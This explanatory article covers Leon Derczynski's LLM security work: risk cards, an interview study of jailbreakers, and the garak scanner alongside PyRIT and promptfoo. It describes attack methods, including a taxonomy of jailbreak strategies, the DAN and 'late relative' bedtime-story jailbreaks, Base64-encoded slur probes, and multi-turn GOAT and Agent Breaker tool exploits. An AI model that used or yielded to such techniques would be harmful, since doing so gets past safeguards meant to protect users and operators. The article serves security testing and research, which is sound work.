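# Leon Derczynski's influence on the tools and practice of LLM security

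## Derczynski, the risk cards and the interview study of red teamers

Leon Derczynski is a computer scientist who specializes in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He works on the security of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He wrote garak, an open-source scanner that sends many attack prompts to a model and automatically judges the replies. He also co-wrote two papers, both first released in 2023, that deal more with people than with software. One proposed risk cards, short structured records of the ways a model's output can hurt someone. The other reported interviews with people who attack language models, many of them for fun.

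Derczynski is a principal research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA and also holds a post at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU). NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*, an undated staff biography, gives his Copenhagen title as professor, while IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU researcher develops software to secure Large Language Models* called him an associate professor in September 2024. The NVIDIA biography also lists him on the core team of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a widely read list of security risks. It credits him with work for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and with founding SIGSEC, the special interest group on NLP security within the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A conference biography, InfoconDB's *Leon Derczynski*, adds that he consults with governments and supranational bodies, but names none. Biographies like these are good evidence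 that he held the roles but show little of what he did in them. SIGSEC is the best documented of these activities. ACL SIGSEC runs talks, a mailing list and a yearly workshop, and has listed connecting computational linguists with information security among its aims. The ACL's archive page, *Special Interest Group for Security*, lists 16 papers from the group's first workshop on LLM security, in 2025.

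### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Both work for the same side, and the purpose is to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. The term spread to computer security and from there to AI development. LLM red teaming means looking for a language model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. It requires less of the attacker than older kinds of hacking, because the attacker can type ordinary sentences and read the result.

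A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, such as one that gets a chatbot to give drug recipes its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. This works because an operator usually builds an application by putting instructions in front of whatever the user types, and the model receives both as one run of text, with no reliable way to tell the trusted part from the rest. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) report an example from a participant in their interview study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. Someone had shown him a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. He explained the attack, the other person tried it, and the site produced pictures of beheadings.

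The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes community-written lists of the most common security problems in software. Steve Wilson, then at Contrast Security, wrote the first draft of its list for language models by himself over a weekend in spring 2023. He then led a core team of 15 and more than 100 active contributors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. By version 1.1, in October 2023, OWASP (2023) counted nearly 500 experts on the wider team. Derczynski's contribution is hard to isolate. Inie and colleagues cite the list with his name third, but the names after Wilson's are in alphabetical order.

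Prompt injection heads the 2026 edition, as set out in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Next come the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its job needs. The other seven are:

- supply chain weaknesses
- poisoned data and models
- unbounded consumption, or runaway use of computing and money
- misinformation
- hidden context exposure, in which an attacker reads text that the application keeps from its users
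- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which applications store documents for a model to look up
- improper handling of a model's output.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the contributors had checked their ranking against thousands of real incidents, whereas earlier editions had relied on expert judgement.

### Risk cards

In March 2023, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues published *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, which proposed a way for a company to find out whether a model's weaknesses will hurt someone through its own product. A ranking of weaknesses cannot show this. The paper had seven authors, from universities in the United States, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands and from Canada's National Research Council. Derczynski, the first author, listed the University of Washington and a university in Copenhagen as his affiliations.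 No author listed NVIDIA.

Derczynski and colleagues base the paper on a distinction between three words that people often use loosely. A *hazard* is a potential source of an adverse outcome, such as a bottle of bleach. A *harm* is the adverse outcome, such as a chemical burn. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. They treat a language model's behaviour as the hazard, so the risk depends on where people use the model. A tendency to make things up is dangerous when people ask about politics but may hardly matter when they want help with a novel.

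The authors thought that existing tools missed this. Taxonomies of harm cover the whole field and are too broad for assessing one product. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with a model, are too narrow, because many risks recur from one model to the next and nobody should have to document them afresh. A risk card therefore describes one risk, whatever the model. Its writer must:

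1. name the risk and describe it closely enough to show where it ends
2. cite evidence of harm, or set out a realistic scenario
3. place the risk in existing taxonomies of harm
4. state who may suffer and how, in pairs of a group and a type of harm
5. specify what has to happen before the risk turns into harm
6. give sample prompts with harmful outputs, from real exchanges where possible.

The paper lists five groups for the fourth item: the model's provider, developers, readers of the text, its publishers, and outsiders whom the text describes, who may never learn that it exists. Five of the six types of harm come from a scheme by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which runs from stereotyping to damage to society at large. Derczynski and his colleagues added the sixth, legal harm.

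The format follows four principles. It is *risk-centric*, as explained above. It is *participatory* because anyone may add or edit a card, so that academic and industry laboratories are not the only ones deciding which risks count. It is *dynamic* because contributors can split, merge or retire cards as models change. It is *qualitative* because people probe the model and interpret what they find.

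One of the two worked examples concerns prompt extraction, in which a model reveals the operator's hidden instructions. The card places this under privacy in one taxonomy and under information harms in another. It lists social and financial harm to the developer and legal harm to the provider. Its sample exchange comes from a known attack of December 2022, with the company's name replaced. The most useful entry gives the conditions for harm, which a plain list of vulnerabilities would leave out. Somebody outside the company has to obtain the instructions, recognise them for what they are, and act on them. Derczynski and colleagues cite an account of one such leak that gave away nothing of value.

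The example also shows that the format is somewhat loose. "Financial" is not one of the paper's six types of harm, and neither is "psychological", which appears on the other worked card, for hate speech. A human reader can cope with that, but it makes cards harder to sort and compare, and comparison was one reason for the standard structure. OWASP added the leakage of system prompts to its list in the 2025 edition and widened the entry to hidden context exposure in 2026. The card came first, but the attack was already public when the authors wrote it, so the dates are not evidence that OWASP's contributors drew on it.

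An assessor using the cards first records the application's purpose and the exact model, version, settings and interface under test. The assessor then chooses cards by asking who will use the system, what they will put into it, who will see the output and who is liable if something goes wrong. Standards differ between communities. For example, members of a Reddit forum mentioned in the paper happily describe themselves in terms that would be abusive elsewhere. Somebody then has to choose assessors who know the subject, and for stereotypes the best experts are members of the group concerned. Assessors from the company that supplies the model have a conflict of interest, which openness about the process can reduce but not remove.

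The assessors then take the cards one at a time and probe the model by hand to an agreed depth. They use the sample prompts only as a starting point, since these may well fail on a newer model. They record both failed and successful attempts. Afterwards they write a report and, ideally, add their findings to the shared set.

Derczynski and colleagues released a starter set of risk cards on GitHub and gave up all rights to it. They gathered risks from earlier papers, merged duplicates and kept only those whose harm could be documented. The risks surveyed include quack medical advice, bullying, conspiracy theories, Holocaust denial, fake grassroots campaigns, the exposure of private personal details and instructions for cyber weapons. Most of these are things a model might say to or about people, and only a few are security flaws in OWASP's sense. The set is in English, and its sample outputs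 come from models of 2022 and early 2023, since superseded. The team expected the samples to age, so it advised against naming the model on a card.

They also admitted that the project needed enough active volunteers to grow, and that a company might fill in cards and then do nothing about the risks. garak makes some use of the cards in its reports and in its probes, the components that send the attack prompts.

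### How the interviews were done

The risk cards describe what an assessor should look for but are deliberately vague about how to attack a model, which is the subject of the interview study. Nanna Inie of ITU, Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Derczynski interviewed 28 people by video to learn what people were doing when they attacked language models, why they did it and how. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The three published the final version of the study in the journal *PLOS ONE* in January 2025.

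The researchers found participants by purposive sampling, approaching the people most active in online discussion of jailbreaks, and then by snowball sampling, asking each participant to suggest others. They stopped interviewing when new interviews added little to their existing categories. After the first interview, they began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples improved the conversation.

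The study used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from what participants say instead of starting with a hypothesis. The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person. Two authors annotated three interviews together and then invited one of those interviewees to be a third coder. This was evidently Stray, whom the acknowledgements list among the participants. The three divided ten more interviews among themselves and annotated two jointly, and Inie, the first author, annotated the remaining 13 alone. The first pass produced 265 different tags on more than 2,000 passages, which the authors grouped into 16 categories and a leftover pile.

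A participant helped code the interviews, which brought in inside knowledge but also meant that one of the people under study was interpreting the others. The authors mostly chose not to report how many participants held a given view, because they considered an activity worth recording even if only one person did it that way. The results therefore describe what attackers did, but not how common it was.

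### What the participants were doing, and why

The participants had no agreed name for their hobby or job. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and four prompt injection, and at least 18 other terms came up about once each, including alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" and defined it by five characteristics: it seeks a model's limits, is non-malicious, is manual, is a team effort, and requires what they called an alchemist mindset, a readiness to mix things and see what happens without knowing why.

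The evidence is stronger for some of these five characteristics than for others. The alchemist mindset comes straight from the interviews, where one participant compared his methods to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. The team effort is also well supported, since participants borrowed freely from each other on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack and were careful to give credit. The evidence for the absence of malice is weaker because it rests on what participants said about themselves, and the researchers had recruited people who shared their attacks openly. The researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime.

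Most participants had intrinsic motives, red teaming for its own sake and in their own time. They constantly mentioned curiosity and fun, and one described losing an hour or two to a question he had not meant to pursue. Many also worried about where the technology was heading and wanted to show that its safeguards would fail. Others had external motives: a few worked on professional red teams, one hoped to be hired to do it, and some enjoyed the attention a good screenshot brought.

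Several participants doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the main problem. They talked more about misinformation, automated hacking and systems that an outsider could take over with a sentence. Inie and colleagues drew on these interviews to correct the risk cards paper, which had used "actor" for anyone at risk from a model's output. They argue that the actor is the person who writes the prompt, and that the person affected by the output is better called the subject. One person can be both, as when someone confides in a chatbot and it suggests suicide. Inie and colleagues also distinguish harm that a user deliberately seeks from unsought harm. Someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into an insult will hardly be shocked by it, but a model that leaks private data after twenty turns is dangerous however hard the user had to push.

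### Twelve strategies

Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into five categories containing 12 strategies and 35 techniques, with one technique counted twice because it belongs to two strategies.

| Category | Strategy | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode | Puts the request or the answer into code or an encoding |
| Language | Prompt injection | Passes off user text as instructions to the system |
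| Language | Stylizing | Changes the tone, wording or formatting |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation | Uses distraction or gradual pressure, as one might on a person |
| Rhetoric | Socratic questioning | Asks naive-sounding questions that hint at a social group, to expose bias |
| Possible worlds | Emulations | Has the model imitate a computer system |
| Possible worlds | World building | Describes a setting in which different rules apply |
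| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Asks for a poem, a game or a forum post |
| Fictionalizing | Re-storying | Takes over a narrative and turns it in a new direction |
| Fictionalizing | Roleplaying | Adopts a role, or gives the model one |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Tries again, with a fresh session or different settings |
| Stratagems | Meta-prompting | Asks the model itself for help with the attack |

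The techniques in the study are specific tricks, and developers blocked some of them from week to week while the interviews were still going on. By the time the paper appeared in a journal, many no longer worked on popular models. The strategies are more general, and the authors expected them to last longer. They cite as confirmation taxonomies that other researchers published later, with categories such as persuasion and role play that resemble theirs. This is some evidence, although the authors judged the resemblance themselves, and everyone in the field was looking at much the same public jailbreaks.

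The results of scattershot attacks are hard to interpret. One participant described people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get something toxic in 12 cases and announce that the model is 12% toxic, but others read such a result differently. The same problem applies to any attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a tester counts as successful.

The sample has obvious gaps. Of the 28 participants, 24 gave their gender as male; the authors had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. Participants ranged from senior researchers at Microsoft and Google to someone who handled inventory at a weed farm, but nearly all came from a small circle that posted in public. The sample lacks attackers who keep their methods to themselves. It also mostly lacks corporate red teams with fixed procedures, because few existed. The authors warn that formal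 teams may work differently, though a professional among the participants said that his team had gone back to Twitter to assemble its tools. At the time of the study, participants were mostly typing at chatbots, and the worst result was usually a bad piece of text. Excessive agency has since risen to third place in OWASP's 2026 ranking, as applications give models more tools to act with, and a taxonomy of conversational tricks covers only the first half of an attack that uses those tools.

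### Human judgement and the word "manual"

Both papers favour people over automatic tests. Derczynski and colleagues gave four reasons in the risk card paper. Automatic classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text, based on values their makers often leave unstated. They work best in the few languages with plenty of data. They go out of date, as when filters that treated "toot" as a profanity were used on Mastodon, a social network where it was the word for a post. And assessors who see only a score don't learn how the model fails or whether the test is out of date.

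Derczynski and his co-authors acknowledge that manual assessment is expensive and that reading harmful text for hours wears people down. Manual assessment can also be shaped by hidden values. They say that assessors' backgrounds may affect their judgements, and they recommend writing those backgrounds down.

Inie and colleagues go further and make "manual" part of the definition of red teaming. This is more a choice about what to study than a finding from the interviews, because they cited several automated attacks and explained that they were interested in people who write prompts by hand. They justify the choice by arguing that the craft depends on intuition and experience, and that some of it is lost when engineers automate it.

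Even Derczynski's own university, the IT University of Copenhagen, has not used the definition consistently. Its January 2025 press article, *New ITU research analyses attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated four of the five characteristics, leaving out the alchemist mindset, but introduced the study as being about people with malicious purposes. Four months earlier, the university had described garak as a tool for red teaming, but garak runs its attacks automatically, so a garak scan would not count as red teaming under the definition Derczynski co-wrote. The study mentions garak separately, among tools that run attacks in a structured way to evaluate a model's security.

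## How garak scans a model, and how PyRIT and promptfoo differ

Derczynski wrote the first version of garak in spring 2023, during a sabbatical at the University of Washington, and released it that June. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) described the design a year later in *garak*. Derczynski, Erick Galinkin and Jeffrey Martin were at NVIDIA, and their co-authors were Subho Majumdar, of the company vijil, and Inie.

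garak is modelled on Nmap, a 1997 program that sends packets of data across a network and uses the responses to identify the machines there and the services they run. garak similarly sends prompts to a model and examines its replies. In December 2024 the project's introductory page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, described the tool as "nmap for LLMs". The comparison explains the method well, but a network port is usually either open or closed, whereas a language model may refuse a prompt once and obey it the next time. Whether a reply counts as a failure also depends on the deployer's stated policy on what the model may and may not do. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in the garak paper that where a deployer has no policy, getting nasty text out of its model "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

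### One run, from command to report

The user starts garak from the command line and names a target, the model or dialogue system under test. The user can also choose which probes to run; by default, garak runs every probe that its developers have marked as active. Garak then loads a generator, which connects it to the target. A generator can be anything that takes text and returns text, so the target may be a model on the user's computer, a commercial service, a company's chatbot or a program that contains no language model.

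A component called the harness manages the rest. According to garak's reference documentation, the default harness loads one probe at a time, looks up the detectors that the probe's author chose, sends the prompts and runs the detectors on the replies.

The user can also put a buff between the probe and the generator to change the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them, lowercasing them, or translating them into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compared this to fuzzing, in which security testers feed a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it.

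An attack success rate from garak means little without the settings used. Suppose a probe holds 50 prompts and garak collects five replies to each, making 250 attempts. If a detector flags 40 replies, the success rate is 40/250, or 16%. The user then adds a buff that keeps every prompt and adds a variant of each in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, which doubles the attempts to 500. If the plain prompts again produce 40 hits and the encoded ones only 10, the rate falls to 50/500, or 10%, although the model is no safer. Garak's default number of replies per prompt has also changed, from ten in December 2024 to five now.

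The 16% could also describe two very different models. The 40 hits might come from eight prompts that worked every time, or from 40 prompts that each worked once in five tries. To separate such cases garak reports a second figure, hit@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* tries with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over all the prompts. For a prompt with *n* replies, of which *c* are hits, the estimate is

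hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the probability that *k* replies, drawn at random from the *n*, contain no hit. In the invented example hit@1 is 16% either way. But hit@5 is 16% for the first model, because only eight of the 50 prompts ever work, and 80% for the second. The argument for the measure in garak's *Reporting* is that an attacker who can keep retrying needs to succeed only once.

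garak writes three files. The report log has an entry for every attempt, with the prompt, the replies and the detectors' results. The hit log holds only the attempts that a detector marked as successful. The third file is an HTML page that summarises the run by category, then by probe and then by detector. By default garak adds a 95% confidence interval to a success rate once there are at least 30 results. Unless someone has measured the detector's accuracy, the calculation treats the detector as perfect, so the interval covers chance variation in the replies but not mistakes in judging them.

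The HTML page also grades results from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), a scale borrowed from the American military's DEFCON alert levels. One grade is based on the share of replies that passed, and another on a Z-score, which is the target's pass rate minus the average for a reference set of models, divided by the standard deviation of that set. garak's developers allow no more than two models from any one provider in the reference set and prefer models whose weights anyone can download. When garak combines several grades, it keeps the lowest so that good results elsewhere do not hide a serious failure. However, a model that fails often can still get a high Z-score grade if the reference models fail more often.

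### Keywords, classifiers and judges

A single run can produce far too much text for anyone to read, so the detectors matter as much as the attacks. In the garak paper, Derczynski and colleagues printed samples from a scan of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The scan's hit log alone had 11,426 entries.

The simplest detectors look for keywords. One family of jailbreaks tells the model to become "DAN", short for "do anything now", and the matching detector searches the reply for strings such as "DAN" or "successfully jailbroken". Another detector checks a public index to see whether the software packages a model recommends exist, because an attacker could register a name the model invented and publish malicious code under it. Keyword detectors are fast and easy to understand, but each one finds only the problem its author anticipated.

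They also cannot distinguish between a model using a word and talking about it. In one printed sample, garak prompted GPT-3.5 with a sentence about what Donald Trump calls Senator Warren, cut off after the letters "po". The model completed the name "Pocahontas" and added that many people find it derogatory. garak recorded this as a successful attempt to make the model output an ethnic slur.

Trained classifiers detect failures that have no fixed wording, such as toxicity or support for a false claim. They can recognise an insult that isn't on any list, but they also make the errors that the risk cards paper warned of. In version 0.10.0, released in 2024, garak's developers added a third kind of detector with the first LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded.

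Different detectors can give different results for the same replies. garak's *Reading the results* describes a July 2023 scan of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using a probe designed to elicit profanity. One detector, a list of offensive words about mental disability, flagged three of the 20 replies, a failure rate of 15%. garak also checked those replies against other word lists and reported each result separately. The failure rate therefore depends on the probe and detector as well as the model.

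### Fixed probes and adaptive probes

Most of the probes in the 2024 paper send prewritten prompts. garak's developers wrote some of these themselves, including the requests for malware, but took many from other people's work. One probe uses 666 jailbreak prompts that other researchers collected from online communities. Several probes reproduce tricks that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted on Twitter. Much of garak's contribution was to turn scattered research code into parts that run against any target.

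Fixed prompts become less effective as developers train their models to resist them. The paper therefore also included an adaptive probe, atkgen, which generates new prompts based on the target's replies. To build it, the team took a collection of conversations in which people had tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave, kept those in which a classifier found a toxic reply, and trained GPT-2 to imitate the human side. They then ran it in short conversations with seven targets.

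| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

The attacker drew toxic replies from every target, a respectable result for a small, five-year-old model that could see only the target's latest message. But the figures are rough. Derczynski and colleagues gave the number of conversations per target as both ten and twenty, with five replies per conversation, so 1.0% can hardly mean more than one toxic reply. They also used the same classifier to choose the training data and score the results, and described its quality as unknown.

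Later versions have gone much further in this direction. NVIDIA (2025) released version 0.12.0 in July 2025 with probes, contributed by Galinkin, for models that accept audio. Version 0.15.0 brought the larger change. According to Cankurt's *Garak*, a review on an application security site, it added GOAT, a multi-turn probe, and Agent Breaker, a probe for models that use tools. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* dates that release to May 2026, with 0.16.0 following in August and 0.17.0 in September. Version 0.18.0 was out by December 5, with more than 190 probes by NVIDIA's count.

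GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) is a method from researchers at Meta. An attacking model is given a goal, such as obtaining instructions for making explosives, and exchanges messages with the target for up to five turns. Before each message, it summarizes the target's last response, assesses how far that is from the goal and picks a strategy, such as adopting a persona or wrapping the request in a hypothetical. The target receives only the finished message. An internal judge stops the conversation when it detects a success, and a separate detector then scores the outcome. garak's developers recommend three different models for attacker, target and judge, because one model in several roles may miss successful attacks.

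Agent Breaker addresses what OWASP calls excessive agency. The user describes the agent's tools in a file, or garak asks the agent to list them. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes an exploit. By default, it makes up to five attempts per tool, each in a new conversation and informed by the earlier failures. A judge decides from the agent's replies whether the exploit worked. This is a limitation, since an agent may report deleting a file when it hasn't, or delete one without mentioning it. According to garak's documentation, Agent Breaker and GOAT are both off by default, so a scan with standard settings may produce a clean report without attacking the agent's tools.

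### The risk cards and the interview study in the code

Derczynski's earlier work enters garak in two places. The more obvious is a group of probes called lmrc, for Language Model Risk Cards. In 2024 there were eight:

- anthropomorphisation
- bullying
- deadnaming, or using a transgender person's former name
- profanity
- quack medicine
- sexual content
- sexualisation
- slurs.

These probes cover only part of the starter set, and they automate work that was meant for people to do by hand. A probe can send the kind of prompt a card describes, but it has no equivalent of the card's entry on the conditions for harm.

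The other place is the report, where garak can use each probe's tags to group results by OWASP category, by the categories of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, a non-profit archive of AI failures) or by risk card. Derczynski and colleagues warned in the garak paper that different groupings put the failures under different headings, so users should choose one that suits their application. The December 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists tags from OWASP, AVID, a standard list of software weaknesses, the EU AI Act and the interview study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. That list does not include the risk cards, although the lmrc probes are still there.

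The interview study has become more important to garak's design, at least as the project's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes it. That design separates an attack's technique from its intent, which is the behaviour the attacker wants. In one well-known technique, the attacker asks the model to play a late relative who used to recite something comforting at bedtime. The intent might be to get a working Windows product key, or hate speech. Separating the two lets garak try one technique with many intents. garak puts the results in a grid of techniques against intents, and identifies the techniques by their tags from the interview study, whatever grouping the user has chosen for the rest of the report.

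The same feature tests whether a model will produce a behaviour when someone simply asks for it. garak's developers call the result an observed policy. It records what the model does, and garak can compare it with a deployer's own policy, which describes what the model should do. It also gives a baseline, because if a model hands out product keys on request, getting one through a bedtime story doesn't show that the story made a difference. In July 2026 the developers described the feature as experimental and incomplete, and they did not yet have tests for every behaviour on their list.

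### PyRIT: parts for a red team

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in February 2024. Its AI Red Team built the tool while doing its own work of attacking Microsoft's products, and the design suits professional red teamers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the simplest attack passes a prompt through converters, sends it to a target and has a scorer judge the reply. Converters are roughly equivalent to garak's buffs, and scorers to its detectors.

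PyRIT leaves more for the user to assemble than garak does. A garak probe comes with its prompts and recommended detectors, and the user can run all of them with one command. A PyRIT user can stack several converters, involve more than one target in an attack and choose how to score the result. Microsoft's *User guide* lists converters for text, audio, images and video, and scorers that give a yes-or-no answer, a rating on a scale or a category. A scorer can also send the reply to a language model for judgement.

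PyRIT had multi-turn attacks from the start. ITPro's report on the release, *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems*, mentioned both single-turn and multi-turn styles. PyRIT now offers Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates over the conversation. garak was mainly a single-turn tool in 2024, apart from atkgen, so the two tools clearly differed in this respect. They now differ mostly in their defaults.

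Microsoft has also moved PyRIT towards garak's way of working. PyRIT now has a command-line scanner, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes as the primary way to run assessments. It runs scenarios, which combine attacks, data and scoring much as a garak probe and its detectors do. PyRIT also has a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for people who would rather attack a system by hand. garak has no close equivalent, and CoPyRIT is closer than garak to the manual craft in the interview study.

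garak and PyRIT can both test a complete application as well as a model on its own. garak connects to applications, including ones with guardrails and tools attached, over the web or through Python code. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, PyRIT can also operate a web browser, which helps when an application can't be reached any other way.

### promptfoo and the ownership of the tools

promptfoo divides its tests into plugins, which supply the kinds of harmful request, and strategies, which determine how to deliver them. This is close to the split between intent and technique that garak's developers are still building. In July 2026 *Augustus*, the documentation of a competing scanner, credited promptfoo with 119 plugins and 36 strategies and garak with more than 160 probes. These numbers say little about which tool tests more, because a probe may hold one prompt or several hundred.

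promptfoo offers multi-turn attacks too. Sauter, in *Introducing GOAT*, announced its version of the Meta method in November 2024, about a year and a half before garak had one.

promptfoo is also a commercial product. Its free plan includes vulnerability scanning and 10,000 red-team probes a month, according to Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, an investor research note, while shared dashboards and continuous monitoring are among the features that cost money. Giskard, a French company, makes a similar division: Rivera Campos (2025), in *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*, announced adaptive attacks for its Hub platform and described its open-source scanner as basic.

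garak and PyRIT have no paid tier of this kind. Each is free software that a large company maintains with outside contributors. NVIDIA has hosted garak's code since November 2024 and, as Rubinlake notes, has committed itself to contributing in the long term and keeping the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The project's page still carries a copyright notice in Derczynski's name, dating from 2023. PyRIT belongs to Microsoft, whose AI Red Team builds it with a community of contributors.

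### What other tools have taken from garak

The clearest borrowing from garak is in PyRIT, which has a family of tests named after it. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes these tests as inspired by garak. The encoding test encodes a harmful text, asks the target to decode it and checks whether the text comes back. Microsoft says the test mimics garak's encoding probe and by default uses the same data, a set of slurs and a set of malicious web code. In the sample run with Base64, GPT-4o decoded and repeated a slur in 18 of 20 attempts.

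Microsoft reimplemented the test in PyRIT, so PyRIT can run it without garak. The borrowed test covers one kind of attack in a large toolkit. garak's developers credit the idea for the encoding attacks to the security researcher Kai Greshake, but Microsoft took the choice of encodings and data and the scoring method from garak. Derczynski worked on that part of garak's code himself, since the release notes for version 0.10.0 list him as the author of changes to the encoding probes.

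The evidence from Augustus is less direct. Its commands use the words "probe", "detector" and "buff". The first two are ordinary security terms, but "buff" is an unusual word for an alteration to a prompt, so Augustus's developers probably took the vocabulary from garak.

For promptfoo there is no comparable sign. Its GOAT attack resembles garak's because both follow the Meta research, and promptfoo had it first.

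## Who uses garak: NVIDIA, other companies and researchers

Derczynski released garak on 13 June 2023 under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use GPL software, but a company that distributes a program built from it must offer the source code on the same terms, which deters many firms that sell software. The project later switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies include garak in closed-source products if they keep the legal notices.

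NVIDIA was involved in garak before it took over the code. Derczynski and Galinkin already worked there when they demonstrated garak in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The code was still in Derczynski's personal account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A month later, the IT University of Copenhagen reported that he was maintaining garak with a team at NVIDIA, and in November the code moved to NVIDIA's account. On garak's website, Derczynski and colleagues explain that the tool has no homepage on NVIDIA's site because the project is research-led.

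The first release of garak came out of Derczynski's sabbatical, but some later accounts credit NVIDIA with creating it. In January 2025 NVIDIA described garak as the work of its research team, and a tutorial from the data company Databricks credits NVIDIA's AI Red Team with introducing it. Credit for later work is harder to divide. Derczynski heads the project together with one of NVIDIA's product teams, Galinkin and Martin work on it as NVIDIA employees, and volunteers contribute attacks and fixes. Volunteers were involved early, and garak's chat server had more than 300 members by the time of the DEF CON demonstration.

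### What NVIDIA does with the results

NVIDIA scans its own models with garak before releasing them. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out the company's risk policy, which applies from August 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, and call garak "a highest-priority assessment of models before release". They write that the scan finds weak spots for human red teamers to focus on, and that engineers can repeat it as the model changes.

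The passage on garak specifies no result that would hold a model back. The policy sorts models into five risk levels based on what they can do, where people will use them and how independently they act. Garak scores do not affect the level. Level-four models need approval from the head of a business unit, and level-five models from an independent committee. The policy is good evidence that NVIDIA runs the scans, but not that a bad scan has ever stopped a release. Derczynski is also the third of the policy's four authors, and the policy gives his own tool a high priority.

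*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the garak passage in scoring the safety policies of 12 AI companies for the organisation SaferAI. It gives NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red teaming by third parties. This criterion measures whether a company commits to letting outsiders look for risks nobody has listed yet. NVIDIA's use of garak does not meet it, because NVIDIA runs the scanner itself, mostly with known attacks. Most of the 12 companies likewise scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised.

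NVIDIA also promotes garak as a way to test NeMo Guardrails, its open-source software that can reject or rewrite a model's prompts and block or edit its replies. According to Derczynski's NVIDIA biography, the product team that makes Guardrails shares responsibility for garak. A developer can scan a model with the filters off and again with them on. The drop in the attack success rate measures how many of garak's attacks the filters stop, which may differ from how many they would stop from a person who knew about them. Researchers at Fujitsu had already noted the pairing of garak with Guardrails in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024).

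In a post about a "safety recipe" for AI agents, NVIDIA described giving an open-weight model extra safety training, which raised its garak security score from 56% to 63% with no measurable loss of accuracy on other tasks. The score is the share of garak's probes on which the model did better than average, not the share of attacks it resisted. Like garak's Z-score grades, it can therefore look good for a model that often fails. An average model should score around 50%, so the training moved this one from slightly above average to a little further above it. The post does not give the number of attacks that still worked.

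NVIDIA recommends using such scores to decide whether to deploy a model. The post says that a model that has met a company's own thresholds in every evaluation "can be considered trusted for deployment". This is scanner-based assurance, in which a company treats a scan's results as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. But the post adds that some risk always remains after training and that companies should keep filters running. In the post, NVIDIA thanks about 20 people, including Derczynski and Galinkin.

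NVIDIA uses garak in at least two of its own tools. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes one of them, NeMo Auditor, an early-access release with limited support. The user defines a target, chooses probes and detectors, and gets garak's usual reports. The user has to install garak separately, so Auditor is mainly a way to run it from inside NVIDIA's platform.

The other is a container for NeMo Evaluator that packages garak with everything it needs to run. NVIDIA last updated it in March 2026. Its 76 default probes include six of the eight that Derczynski and his colleagues based on the risk cards. Two other defaults affect the scores. The container cuts replies off after 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so detectors can't check for anything harmful that the model would have written later. It also sets the model's randomness low, so the model is more likely to give the same answer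 when a prompt is repeated, and extra tries find less.

NVIDIA (2024) reported that Derczynski and Galinkin attacked models from several companies, including its own. They got models to write malware, produce forbidden content and repeat their training data, and they generated new strings of text that break a model's restrictions when added to a prompt. The results were used as teaching material at DEF CON, a security conference. NVIDIA did not report changing its models in response. It also taught a two-day course on attacking machine learning systems that August at Black Hat, another security conference. The published outline covers prompt injection and tools for assessing models but does not mention garak by name.

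### Products built on garak

Outside NVIDIA, the best-documented user of garak is Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses. After buying Chatterbox Labs, Red Hat built a test harness around garak and included it in version 3.4 of its AI platform. The harness is a technology preview, which means customers can try it before Red Hat fully supports it.

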